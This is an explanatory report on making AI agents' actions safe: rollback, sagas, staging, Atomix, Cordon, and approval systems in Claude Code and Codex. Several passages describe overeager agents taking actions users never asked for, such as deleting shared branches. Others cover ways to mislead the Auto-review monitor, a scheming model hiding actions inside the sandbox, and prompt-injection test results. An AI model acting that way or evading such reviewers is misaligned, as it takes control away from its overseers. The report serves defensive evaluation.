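They also took 50 runs that had failed while carrying on and retried each from the same point. The agent completed 30% of them when it could rewind and 8% when it couldn't.

Zhuang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Without the note, success on MettleBench with GPT-5.4 fell from 87.8% to 51.2%. Restoring only the files gave 65.9%. Restoring only the context gave 43.9%, well below the 62.2% for never rewinding, probably because the restored context described files that had since changed. A host application that rewinds only the conversation could therefore perform worse than one that never rewinds.

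MettleBench favours rewinding because many of its tasks include operations that ordinary tools can't undo. The agent also learns which requirement it missed after each failed submission, whereas the shop's agent may not find out that it made a mistake. The gain of 4.4 points on Terminal-Bench may be a better guide to other work, though it also comes from tasks with automatic checks.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, add a separate reviewer, also a language model, that can decide to rewind when the agent hasn't noticed a problem. The system tries to return to the latest checkpoint that removes the cause of the failure, so the agent keeps as much good work as possible. It also separates lasting lessons from facts that the rewind has made false, such as a note that "the new prices are in the file" when the file is back to its old state. The method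 raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points over the methods they compared it with.

AgentRewind does not restore anything outside the workspace, and it skips some workspace files, such as those that hold passwords. Restoring an agent's memory does not undo its actions in outside systems, so the agent may repeat them.

### What UndoBench measured

*UndoBench* didn't test the restoration of an earlier state, though it seems to show that undoing works poorly. Its main experiment paired each of 2,880 runs with an otherwise identical run in which a write took effect but the reply was lost. Agents using two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the tasks without this fault. With it, they completed 39.0% without duplicating anything. The middle column below counts only tasks that the agent had completed in the run without a fault.

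| Method | Recovered from the fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Retry with idempotency keys | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Undo method (EvoUndo-RB1) | 43.9% | 51.7% |

The undo method keeps a journal of the agent's writes and consults it after a failure. But the researchers gave it no way to check with a service whether a write had taken effect, and no actions to reverse one, so it could only retry a limited number of times and did about as well as plain retrying. They left checkpoints and compensation out of the comparison, partly because they couldn't take snapshots of remote services. The result still shows that a journal is of little use to an agent that can neither check nor reverse its writes.

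Keys helped only a little because few of the services honoured them. When the researchers made the services in all 12 tasks honour them, recovery with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, rose from 33.2% to 97.2%. With so few tasks, the smaller differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the keys' original 10.7-point advantage runs from 0 to 24.2 points.

Recovery also depended on when the fault occurred. On four tasks with the newer models, every method recovered about 77% of the time if the fault came before any change. If the fault left a change half finished, retrying, keys and the undo method all failed every time. Checking before each retry recovered 25.9% of the time, but only on one task. On another task, a leftover Git lock file blocked every further attempt. A transaction prevents half-finished changes when they are all in one database, which is a good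 reason to design the shop's tools around transactions where possible.

### Judging a claim that something can be undone

Waghmare and Sufi conclude that having an undo command doesn't justify letting an agent act alone. Besides their three conditions for exact restoration, they require a tested way to restore the earlier state and protection for later work. The shop also needs to know how long the copy will last and whether the agent could destroy it. It can ask whoever says that a change is reversible about all of these.

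| Question | An answer that should worry the shop |
|---|---|
| What does the copy include? | The site's files, but not the database |
| Who confirmed that it exists? | Nobody has looked since the backup program was installed |
| How long will it last? | 30 days, though some errors come to light at the end of the quarter |
| Who can restore it, and when? | Only the hosting company, on weekdays |
| Can the agent change or delete it? | Yes, it's in the same account |
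| What happens to work done since? | Today's orders disappear |
| Has anything left the system? | Customers have already had emails with the wrong price |
| When did someone last restore it, and how long did it take? | Never |

The shop can answer the last question with a rehearsal. An employee makes a test copy of the shop's database, deletes some orders as the agent might, and adds a new order as a customer would. The employee then restores the deleted orders from the real backup, following the written instructions and using the account they would have in an emergency. The rehearsal succeeds if the deleted orders are back, the new order is still there and nothing else has changed. The time the restoration takes is a rough estimate of how long the shop would be without those orders after a real mistake. The shop should repeat the rehearsal whenever it changes its database, its backup schedule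 or the people responsible.

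## Staging and compensating actions on outside services

The shop can restore its own database from a backup, but it has no backup of a customer's bank account or a supplier's order book. For the agent's actions on another company's system, the shop can either hold them back until it is sure (staging) or offset them afterwards (compensation). Database researchers developed both methods decades before anyone built AI agents.

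### Gray's real actions

Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, classified a computer system's actions by whether they can be undone. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. Protected actions, such as ordinary database updates, can and must be undone if the transaction fails. "Real" actions, such as operating a cash dispenser or an airplane's wing, can't be undone.

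Under Gray's rule, the system only logs real actions while a transaction is running, and carries them out once the transaction commits. Each action has a number so that the system doesn't repeat it when restarting after a crash. The shop's host application could treat email the same way. When the agent calls its email tool, the application would store the message and send it only after the rest of the task has succeeded.

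Waiting is harder when each step needs another company's answer. Gray used the example of a human travel agent who negotiates with airlines, car rental firms and hotels before billing the customer. The airline considers a reservation complete once it is made, so abandoning the rest of the trip doesn't cancel it. The travel agent has to compensate with another transaction, a cancellation. Gray proposed that each completed step return the name and details of its compensating step, and that the system keep these in a log that people can read. If no automatic remedy exists, the compensating step might send someone the message "Help, I can't handle this".

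Gray later told The Register (*Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray*, 2006) that 25 years of work on more elaborate schemes had brought little success, and that compensation was still the best anyone could do when something went wrong.

### Sagas

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting long transactions, which tie up a database and delay short ones, into sequences of smaller transactions called sagas. Either every step in a saga succeeds, or the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has already done.

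Suppose the shop handles an order by reserving a lamp, charging the card and then booking a courier. If the courier booking fails, the shop refunds the charge and then releases the lamp. In general, if step n fails, the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order, from step n − 1 back to step 1, because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

A compensating step must also preserve changes that others have made. Suppose the agent reserves three of the shop's 20 lamps and a customer then buys one, leaving 16 in stock. Adding three back gives the correct figure of 19, whereas resetting the stock to 20 would erase the sale. Gray noted that additions and subtractions suit this kind of compensation because they give the same result in any order, but said nobody knew how far the method would generalise.

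Others can see the effects of a saga's steps before the whole saga finishes. While the agent waits for the courier, other customers see 17 lamps in stock, and someone who wants 18 may go elsewhere because of an order that later fails.

### A trip over budget

Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that has €1,500 to book a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they cost €1,600. The agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the customer loses €900. The saga fails even though every tool call worked, because the flight booking has no compensating action.

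Cancelling the hotel was also a poor response, because keeping both bookings and asking the customer for another €100 would have cost much less than forfeiting the flight. A host application that runs compensating steps automatically should therefore compare their cost with the cost of continuing.

The agent avoids this problem if it can ask for prices first. It adds €900 and €700, sees that the trip is over budget, and can look for a cheaper hotel before booking anything.

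A quote helps only if the price still applies when the agent books. Suppose the agent finds a hotel for €580, which brings the total to €1,480, and buys the flight. If the hotel has since raised its price to €650, the trip costs €1,550 and the agent again has a flight it can't return. A hold would prevent this. The agent reserves the room at €580 until noon, buys the flight, and then confirms the room. If the flight has sold out, the agent lets the hold lapse and nobody loses money.

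### Ways to stage an action

Quotes and holds are two of several ways to prepare an action without completing it.

| Form | What happens before confirmation | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Preview, or dry run | The tool reports what it would change | The data may change before the real run |
| Quote | The service states a price | The price may rise |
| Hold | The service reserves something for a limited time | The hold may lapse before the agent confirms it |
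| Draft | The mail program saves a message without sending it | The facts may change before someone sends it |
| Delayed sending | The message waits in a queue, for ten minutes, say | It goes out unless someone stops it in time |
| Plan, then apply | The tool saves a list of exact changes, and later makes only those | The system may have changed since the tool made the plan |

A draft is safer than a delayed message when nobody is watching. If the shop's staff are asleep, the draft stays unsent, but the delayed message goes out.

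A plan-then-apply tool should refuse to apply a plan if the data has changed since it made the plan. For example, if the agent plans to delete 12 test products and a colleague then starts selling one of them, the tool should make a new plan. The tool should also apply the saved plan itself rather than ask the agent to repeat the request, because a model may write a slightly different command the next time.

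The shop can stage card payments too. Many payment services let it authorise a charge, which reserves the money on the customer's card, and collect the money later. If the lamp turns out to be broken, the shop releases the authorisation and has nothing to refund. The customer can't spend the reserved money in the meantime, though.

Holds also help when a reply goes missing. Restate, which makes software for running multi-step programs, advises developers to register the cancellation of a reservation once they have its identifier. If the reply containing the identifier never arrives, the agent can't cancel the reservation, but services that offer such reservations usually cancel them after a time limit. Restate also warns that compensating steps must be idempotent, since they can time out too.

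### Eight ways to end in the wrong state

Trofimov and Novikov list eight failures in three families, and the flight that stayed booked when the trip did not go ahead is an example of one of them. Uncertainty failures come from not knowing whether an action took effect, workflow failures from the order and outcome of the task's own steps, and interaction failures from other agents and people.

| Family | Failure | Example | What the service must offer |
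|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | A charge times out, the agent repeats it, and both go through | A way to recognise repeats, such as an idempotency key |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | A charge times out, the agent assumes that it worked, and the shop ships an unpaid lamp | A reliable answer about the outcome and, for linked writes, a way to commit them together |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | A charge times out, and the agent refunds it without knowing whether it happened | A reliable answer before the refund, or a refund that checks for the charge itself |
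| Workflow | Residue | The agent abandons a trip, but the flight remains | A compensating action that works, or a way to stage the booking |
| Workflow | Premature effect | The agent sends a job offer, and the manager then refuses approval | A preview, a quote or a hold that expires |
| Workflow | Contaminated effect | The agent pursues two plans at once; one reserves a room, the other sends invitations to it, and the agent then drops the first plan and the room | Stable identifiers, so that the host application can track what depends on the room and hold back the invitations |
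| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two agents set different prices for the same lamp, and the price depends on whose request arrives last | A statement of which actions can run in either order, or something that puts them in order |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | The shop withdraws an order, but the supplier has already bought the materials | Control over who sees an action, and when |

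The uncertainty family contains three failures, one for each risky response to a timeout: repeating the action, carrying on as if it had worked, or trying to reverse it. Waiting and asking a person don't count as failures. Refunding a charge without knowing whether it went through counts as a failure even if it did, because the agent was guessing. The refund doesn't count as a failure if the refund service looks for the charge and pays out only if it finds one.

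Whether a premature effect is a failure depends on what the shop has promised. A shop that is willing to send messages early and correct them later wouldn't count it as one. The contaminated invitations do harm even if the agent can withdraw them, because guests may already have planned around the room.

The catalogue leaves out ordinary mistakes, attacks and falsely labelled tools. For example, an agent that books a trip to the wrong city, but stays within budget and has every step confirmed, commits none of the eight failures. Trofimov and Novikov also haven't proved that the list is complete, though they give reasons for what each family includes.

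### What a host application can't guarantee

Some of these failures remain possible however well the host application works. Trofimov and Novikov state four limits, which they derive informally from their definitions:

1. If a service offers no reliable way to settle whether a call took effect, the host application can't both finish the task and guarantee a correct result. Repeating the call risks a duplicate, carrying on risks a missing effect, refunding risks an orphaned refund, and giving up risks residue. Waiting avoids the choice but leaves the task unfinished. Li's proof about late charges is a precise version of this problem.
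2. If two irreversible actions conflict, there is no general way to repair the result. Something has to put them in order beforehand.
3. Once an outsider has seen an action and reacted to it, taking the action back doesn't take back the reaction.
4. The host application can't make irreversible actions on several services happen all together or not at all. If it crashes between two of them, it may be unable to complete the second or undo the first. Preventing this requires every service to support a prepare step, in which it promises to go through with its part before any of them commits.

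These limits come from what the services offer, but the shop can choose its services. If an agent will be making the bookings, a courier that lets the shop hold a booking and check its status is worth a slightly higher price.

### GoEX

An early design for language-model agents relied mainly on undoing actions. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued in *GoEX* that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to check the code or command beforehand. Their software therefore lets the agent act first and the user undo the action afterward. For actions that can't be undone, it uses "damage confinement", which limits how much harm a mistake can do.

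Their main example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. An email can be recalled only for a short time after it is sent, so a cautious user would let the assistant read email but not send it. The same user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the assistant access to their bank account.

Whether an action can be undone depends on how much access the program has. A program with full control of a database can restore it, but a mail provider's customer has less control. Software can work around some of these limits, for instance by saving a copy of each email before deleting it. Saving a version of the whole system after every action would use a lot of resources, so Patil and colleagues suggest grouping actions and saving the state between groups.

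Deleting a Slack message is one example of undoing an action, though colleagues may already have read it. Damage confinement can also be too restrictive when it means removing a permission, since an assistant that can't send email can't finish most customer service tasks. Staging is a compromise in which the agent can write the email but leaves the sending for later.

### SagaLLM

In *SagaLLM*, Chang and Geng (2025) apply sagas to groups of agents. They worry that a language model may lose track of earlier steps in a long task. If an airline cancels a flight, for example, the model may forget that it booked a hotel for the same trip.

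SagaLLM stores each step outside the model, along with its compensating step and a graph of which steps depend on which. When a step fails, the system follows the graph to find what else it must reverse or replan. In one scenario, a traffic alert disrupts a wedding guest's drive, and the graph shows that visits to a gift shop and a tailor need new plans. Separate agents, each given only a small amount of text, check the results because models are poor at finding their own errors.

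Chang and Geng report that this kept plans more consistent than single models did when circumstances changed. Their scenarios, which also include organising a Thanksgiving dinner, are mostly about planning, so they are weaker evidence about refunds and cancellations on real services. A saga also runs each step as it reaches it, so if a later step fails, any emails from earlier steps have already been sent.

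### Atomix

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) combines compensation with Gray's rule that permanent actions must wait. A developer writes a small adapter for each tool that labels the tool's actions and specifies what they read or change.

| Kind of action | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Reserve a hotel room | It runs at once | Atomix runs the compensating action |
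| Bufferable | Write a local file | Atomix holds it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible | Send an email | Atomix holds it | Atomix discards it |

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails the customer a confirmation. The reservations go through immediately, and the agent receives the companies' real replies, but for the email it receives only a notice that the message is queued. Once all the calls finish, the host application closes the list of actions, and Atomix rejects any late additions. If everything is in order, Atomix sends the email. If the flight booking failed, it cancels the other reservations in reverse order and deletes the email.

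"In order" includes other agents' work. Each transaction has a number e, and Atomix keeps a counter for each resource r, such as a particular order. The transaction may commit only when

counter(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed.

The counter reaches e only after every lower-numbered transaction that touches r has finished. Suppose transaction 7 cancels order 5012 while transaction 8, which read the order before the cancellation, is changing its delivery address. Transaction 8 has to wait for 7. Atomix then detects that the order has changed since 8 read it and restarts 8, and the agent sees that the order has been cancelled.

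Mohammadi and colleagues tested email handling with 500 attempts in which the message should not have been sent. They ran 100 attempts for each of five causes: a failed tool, an abandoned plan, outdated information, a veto before the commit, and a timeout.

| Method | Emails wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try, then confirm or cancel | 0 |
| Locks, a log and rollback | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
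| Saga | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with the email wrongly labelled | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 messages in a matching test where sending was correct. The saga did badly because a compensating step can't unsend an email. The other two methods that sent no emails wrongly also hold the email back, so the result favours holding over compensating more than it favours Atomix in particular. Atomix's advantage over them is that it needs less code, with 17 lines per adapter compared with 50 and 30 per tool. The last row matters most to the shop because a single wrong label removed most of the protection.

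Another experiment used customer service tasks with GPT-4.1, an older model, and gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Agents completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix, 16 with checkpoints, and at most two with any of the other six methods, including sagas. Atomix and checkpoints therefore did about equally well at finishing tasks, but checkpoints let 200 unwanted emails through. Real services fail far less often, so the gap between methods would be smaller in ordinary use.

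Another test combined faults with four agents competing over two orders. At the lower of two fault rates, 84% of runs with Atomix ended without a conflict, a duplicate or an unwanted confirmation, compared with 68% of runs with sagas. At the higher rate, the figures were 65% and 24%. Three other methods did about as well as Atomix, though one made agents wait and another rejected some of their work.

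Atomix can't control calls that bypass its adapters, and the tested version runs in a single process on one computer. The fourth limit also applies to it. If a transaction contains two emails, Atomix sends them one after the other. If the second keeps failing, Atomix can only report that the first was sent.

### Cordon

Atomix relies on the developer to supply a check of whether the actions make sense. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that makes such a check itself. The system applies the agent's file changes to a separate copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and records where each result came from. It then examines all the actions together before making anything permanent.

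For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log, and prepares a message for a team chat. Each step is reasonable, but Cordon can detect that the message derives from a file with a secret in it and block the message, even if the summary no longer contains the key's exact text.

Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, and without protection all 45 did damage. They built versions of nine kinds of existing safeguard and tried each on five workflows. The safeguards stopped 14 workflows, detected five only after the damage, and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. In one, a cleanup command stayed inside the agent's permitted folder but would have deleted far more files than the policy allowed. Because Cordon had only staged the deletions, it could count and discard them.

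The researchers designed the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon checks for, which makes the score less impressive. On ordinary benchmark tasks, where a faulty check would hinder agents, they did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90% with it and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% both ways on a subset of Terminal-Bench.

Risky workflows took an average of 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when approval requests were granted. When the requests were refused, the workflows averaged 23.6 seconds because the agent stopped early. Most of the shop's tasks are legitimate and wouldn't stop early, so the shop should expect them to take longer, especially if a busy employee has to respond to the requests.

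Discarding staged changes also worked better than repairing files afterwards. In all 15 trials, Cordon removed the failed step's changes and the task could continue. Restoring files with Git never worked, because it left new files behind. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 trials and failed in the others because it didn't restore file permissions.

If Cordon crashes after dispatching a message, it resends the message only if it has evidence that it never went out. Otherwise it leaves the case for a person to resolve, risking a missing message to avoid a duplicate.

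Trofimov and Novikov judge that Atomix at least partly addresses six of the eight failures, and Cordon four. Neither prevents an agent from wrongly assuming that an action took effect, and neither can stop a supplier from reacting to an order that the shop later withdraws.

### When staging stops useful work

An agent can't negotiate if its messages are held instead of sent. Suppose the shop's agent offers to buy 200 lamps if the maker takes 10% off the price. It can learn the maker's answer only by sending the offer, so if the host application holds the email until the task is complete, the agent can never complete the task. A notice that the message is queued doesn't help the agent decide what to offer next. Trofimov and Novikov accept this objection and conclude that compensation is sometimes the best protection available.

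Staging can still cover the work between one outside reply and the next. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend that a transaction usually cover a single phase of an agent's work, not a whole long task. The agent could look up stock, compare suppliers and draft its offer in one transaction that ends when the offer goes out, then start another when the maker replies.

The shop can also make its offers easy to withdraw and limit what it owes if the agent makes a mistake. An offer might state that it isn't binding until the shop confirms it and that it expires on Friday, and the host application might block any offer above €5,000. The maker can still learn from an offer how much the shop is willing to pay.

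Caution also has drawbacks in ordinary work, as the retail tests in *POLAR* showed. The same experiments included a safeguard adapted from SagaLLM's list of compensating steps. It raised the average score in seven of 18 combinations of model and task type, but lowered it in all six that involved the two strongest models. The adapted version may not reflect how well SagaLLM itself works.

The shop can avoid some of that drawback by holding only the messages that a later failure would make false. It should hold "Your refund is on its way" until the payment service confirms the refund. It can send "We have received your complaint" immediately, because that will be true whatever the agent does next.

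## Deciding which actions need approval

Staging gives the shop time to decide whether an action should go ahead, but it doesn't determine who decides. The host application can allow each tool call, refuse it, ask a person, or ask a classifier, which here means a second AI model that judges whether the call is acceptable.

### Four responses to a tool call

The classes from R0 to R4 are a reasonable starting point for choosing a response. One possible policy for the shop looks like this.

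| Class | Example | Usual response | If nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Look up an order | Allow | Allow |
| R1 | Edit an unpublished page, old text saved | Allow, and report it afterwards | Allow |
| R2 | Charge a card | Ask a classifier up to €100, and a person above that | Hold anything above €100 |
| R3 | Remove a colleague's access | Ask a person | Hold until morning |
| R4 | Send an email | Ask a person | Hold until morning |
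| R4 | Delete the only copy of the database | Refuse | Refuse |

The policy has a €100 limit because an action's class reflects how hard it is to undo, not how much harm it does. A €5 charge and a €5,000 charge are both R2. The policy also needs an exception for routine email, since a shop that sends hundreds of messages a day can't review each one. It might let the agent send fixed templates filled in with the customer's own order details, and require approval for all other email.

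The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the software company Dayos made a similar policy for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests alone, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include changes to live systems and to permissions.

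Dayos lets the agent reset passwords on its own because it considers resets fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi put password changes in R3, which seems the better choice. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset locks the impostor out but doesn't take back whatever they have already read, and an audit two weeks later is too late to prevent that.

### Claude Code's auto mode

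Claude Code has six permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what each one runs without asking, from Manual mode, which runs only reads, to a mode that skips nearly every check and belongs only in isolated environments. Auto mode sends many decisions to a classifier instead of the user. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it is now the starting mode for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Each call goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

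1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow a call, forbid it or require a question. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost any code to run, such as one that approves every command starting with "python".
2. Reads go ahead, and so do edits to files in the project folder, apart from a few protected locations. The first read outside the folder prompts a question.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Its first stage answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it objects, a second stage reasons through the same material and can overrule it.
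4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The second step depends on being able to undo edits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* justifies this step by noting that the user can review edits through version control. Version control covers only committed files, so the shop has to rely on Claude Code's checkpoints for the rest.

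The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action, and keeps an attacker's instructions in a web page from reaching the classifier. Anthropic found that including the explanations and results made the classifier worse at detecting overeager actions. When given only the tool calls, the classifier let fewer dangerous actions through but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

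Because the results are hidden, the classifier can't determine whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" found that ID in a list or invented it. Claude Code supplies some of the missing facts itself. For example, before a command that would discard uncommitted work, it checks the state of the repository and gives the classifier a description of what would be lost.

The classifier also has to judge whether the user agreed to an action. In a case adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. To lift such a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous. For the shop, "Delete the 12 test products" would be enough, but "tidy up the catalogue" would be too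 vague.

Users can also forbid actions in the conversation, for instance by writing "don't deploy until I've checked". But the classifier finds such instructions by rereading the conversation each time, so they can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a firm guarantee to write a rule instead.

### Codex's sandbox and Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, relies more on a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox limits what Codex can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask for approval. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands in its workspace, without network access, and asks before exceeding these limits. It can't change the folder that holds the Git history, even inside the workspace. If a folder has no version control, Codex recommends starting in read-only mode.

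An agent's requests to act outside its sandbox normally go to the user. Since April 2026, users have been able to send them instead to Auto-review, a second agent that approves or denies them. Switching to Auto-review doesn't enlarge the sandbox.

| | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reads, and edits in the project folder | Whatever the sandbox permits, including commands in the workspace |
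| What the reviewing model sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Those, plus the agent's visible messages and the results of its calls |
| If the reviewing model gives no verdict | The call doesn't run | The call doesn't run |
| After repeated refusals | At 3 in a row or 20 in a session, it asks the user | At 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50, it stops the agent's turn |

The two designs treat deletion differently. Suppose the shop's agent runs a shell command that deletes a folder of uncommitted product photos. In Codex, the command stays inside the workspace, so Auto-review doesn't check it. In Claude Code, the command goes to the classifier, which by default blocks commands that irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. However, a sandbox can stop a deletion elsewhere on the computer without relying on a model's judgement. Claude Code also has an optional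 sandbox, and the shop would do best to use it together with the classifier.

Codex used to have a stricter approval policy, called "untrusted", that required the user's approval for changes even when the sandbox allowed them. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed it in August. Users who relied on it now have to write rules that require approval for particular commands, such as "git push".

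A sandbox can make review unnecessary for most of an agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so users would have had three interruptions instead of 720.

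In tests, Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour. Trębacz and colleagues also report ways to mislead it into approving commands, and warn that a scheming model could act inside the sandbox or write a request that looks harmless.

In a test commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios against both products, ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but even without auto mode, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The test therefore shows that Auto-review helped, but provides little evidence about what Claude Code's classifier adds.

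### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips these requests.

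Those figures alone don't prove fatigue. Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. People may also reject a plan because they dislike the approach, not because they see a danger. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of fatigue.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing, but the vendor recorded the answer. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier, which blocked 937 (89%).

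| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Having a person check every command the classifier allowed would have stopped only six more. The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in longer sessions with fewer interruptions. The testers also weren't working in their own codebases. The shop's manager would probably check a command that could delete real orders more carefully than a paid tester would in a practice environment. The practice environment is a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, since it stayed the same throughout.

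Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have picked different modes for different kinds of work. Another limitation is that a model graded the sessions.

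### What a classifier's error rates mean in practice

The classifier did worse in earlier tests. Anthropic ran it on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real overeager actions, which employees had denied or someone had flagged later. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed 17% of the overeager ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

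To see what these rates mean, suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls and ten of them are dangerous.

| Check | Harmless calls blocked | Dangerous calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| First stage only | About 849 | About 0.7 |
| Both stages | About 40 | About 1.7 |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms but misses one more dangerous call. Of the roughly 48 calls it still blocks, only about eight are dangerous. Blocking the other 40 does little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to continue. The 1.7 missed calls could matter a great deal if one of them empties the orders table, so the shop shouldn't make a classifier the only check on an R4 call.

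In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. It concludes that auto mode is much safer than having no checks, but that someone who carefully approves every action may be worse off switching to it. In its August post, Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

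People can review actions carefully only if they don't have too many to review. The shop could ask its manager to approve one list of 12 refunds, with the names and amounts, instead of answering 12 separate prompts. The host application should then make exactly those refunds itself, as a plan-then-apply tool would.

### Who asks when an agent uses MCP tools

Claude Code and Codex have unusually elaborate approval systems, while much other software acts without asking the user at all. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how destructive MCP tools get approval. The host application can ask the user before it forwards a call, or the server can send a question back for the host application to show the user. The second method, called elicitation in MCP, works only if the host application supports it.

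The researchers read the source code of 1,000 server projects from the official MCP registry. They counted a tool as destructive if some use of it could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. They estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step in the server, with a 95% confidence interval of 82% to 95%.

| What the server does before a destructive call | Share of destructive tools |
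|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive, but doesn't ask | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
| Asks the user if it can, and otherwise goes ahead | 0.2% |
| Asks the user, and otherwise refuses | 0.5% |

AI models did most of the labelling. Two people checked 60 tools and agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58 of them. However, they thought the models had labelled some harmless actions, such as renaming a project, as destructive.

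The researchers then examined 41 popular open-source host programs (25 finished applications and 16 toolkits for building agents). By default, 32 of them, including all 16 toolkits, have no approval step for an ordinary MCP call. Of the other nine, seven ask the user, Codex decides from the tool's hints, and one uses a classifier.

Each side often relies on the other to handle approval. The developers of one map-editing server switched its confirmation off by default, explaining that MCP applications check destructive calls themselves. Toolkit makers also leave approval to others, so anyone who builds an agent from a toolkit has to add the approval step. Most of the toolkits have a setting or a hook for it.

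When Yao and colleagues paired the destructive tools with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs ran with no approval step. The share fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor. They judged these seven from documentation. Both figures count possible combinations, so they don't show how often people use each one, and users can change the default approval settings.

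The researchers calculated what three changes would do for the 25 applications.

| Default | Destructive tools that run unapproved | Destructive tools that the server refuses to run | Non-destructive tools that prompt a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every application passes on servers' questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every application asks unless the hints mark a tool as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
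| Every destructive tool refuses unless the user confirms through the server | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Passing servers' confirmation requests on to the user would help little, because so few servers send any. Asking the user to approve every use of a tool not marked as safe would cover all but 5.4% of the destructive tools. Developers had wrongly marked that 5.4% as read-only or non-destructive. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers' search missed many destructive tools. After they adjusted for those, it was at least 10.6% across all 41 programs.

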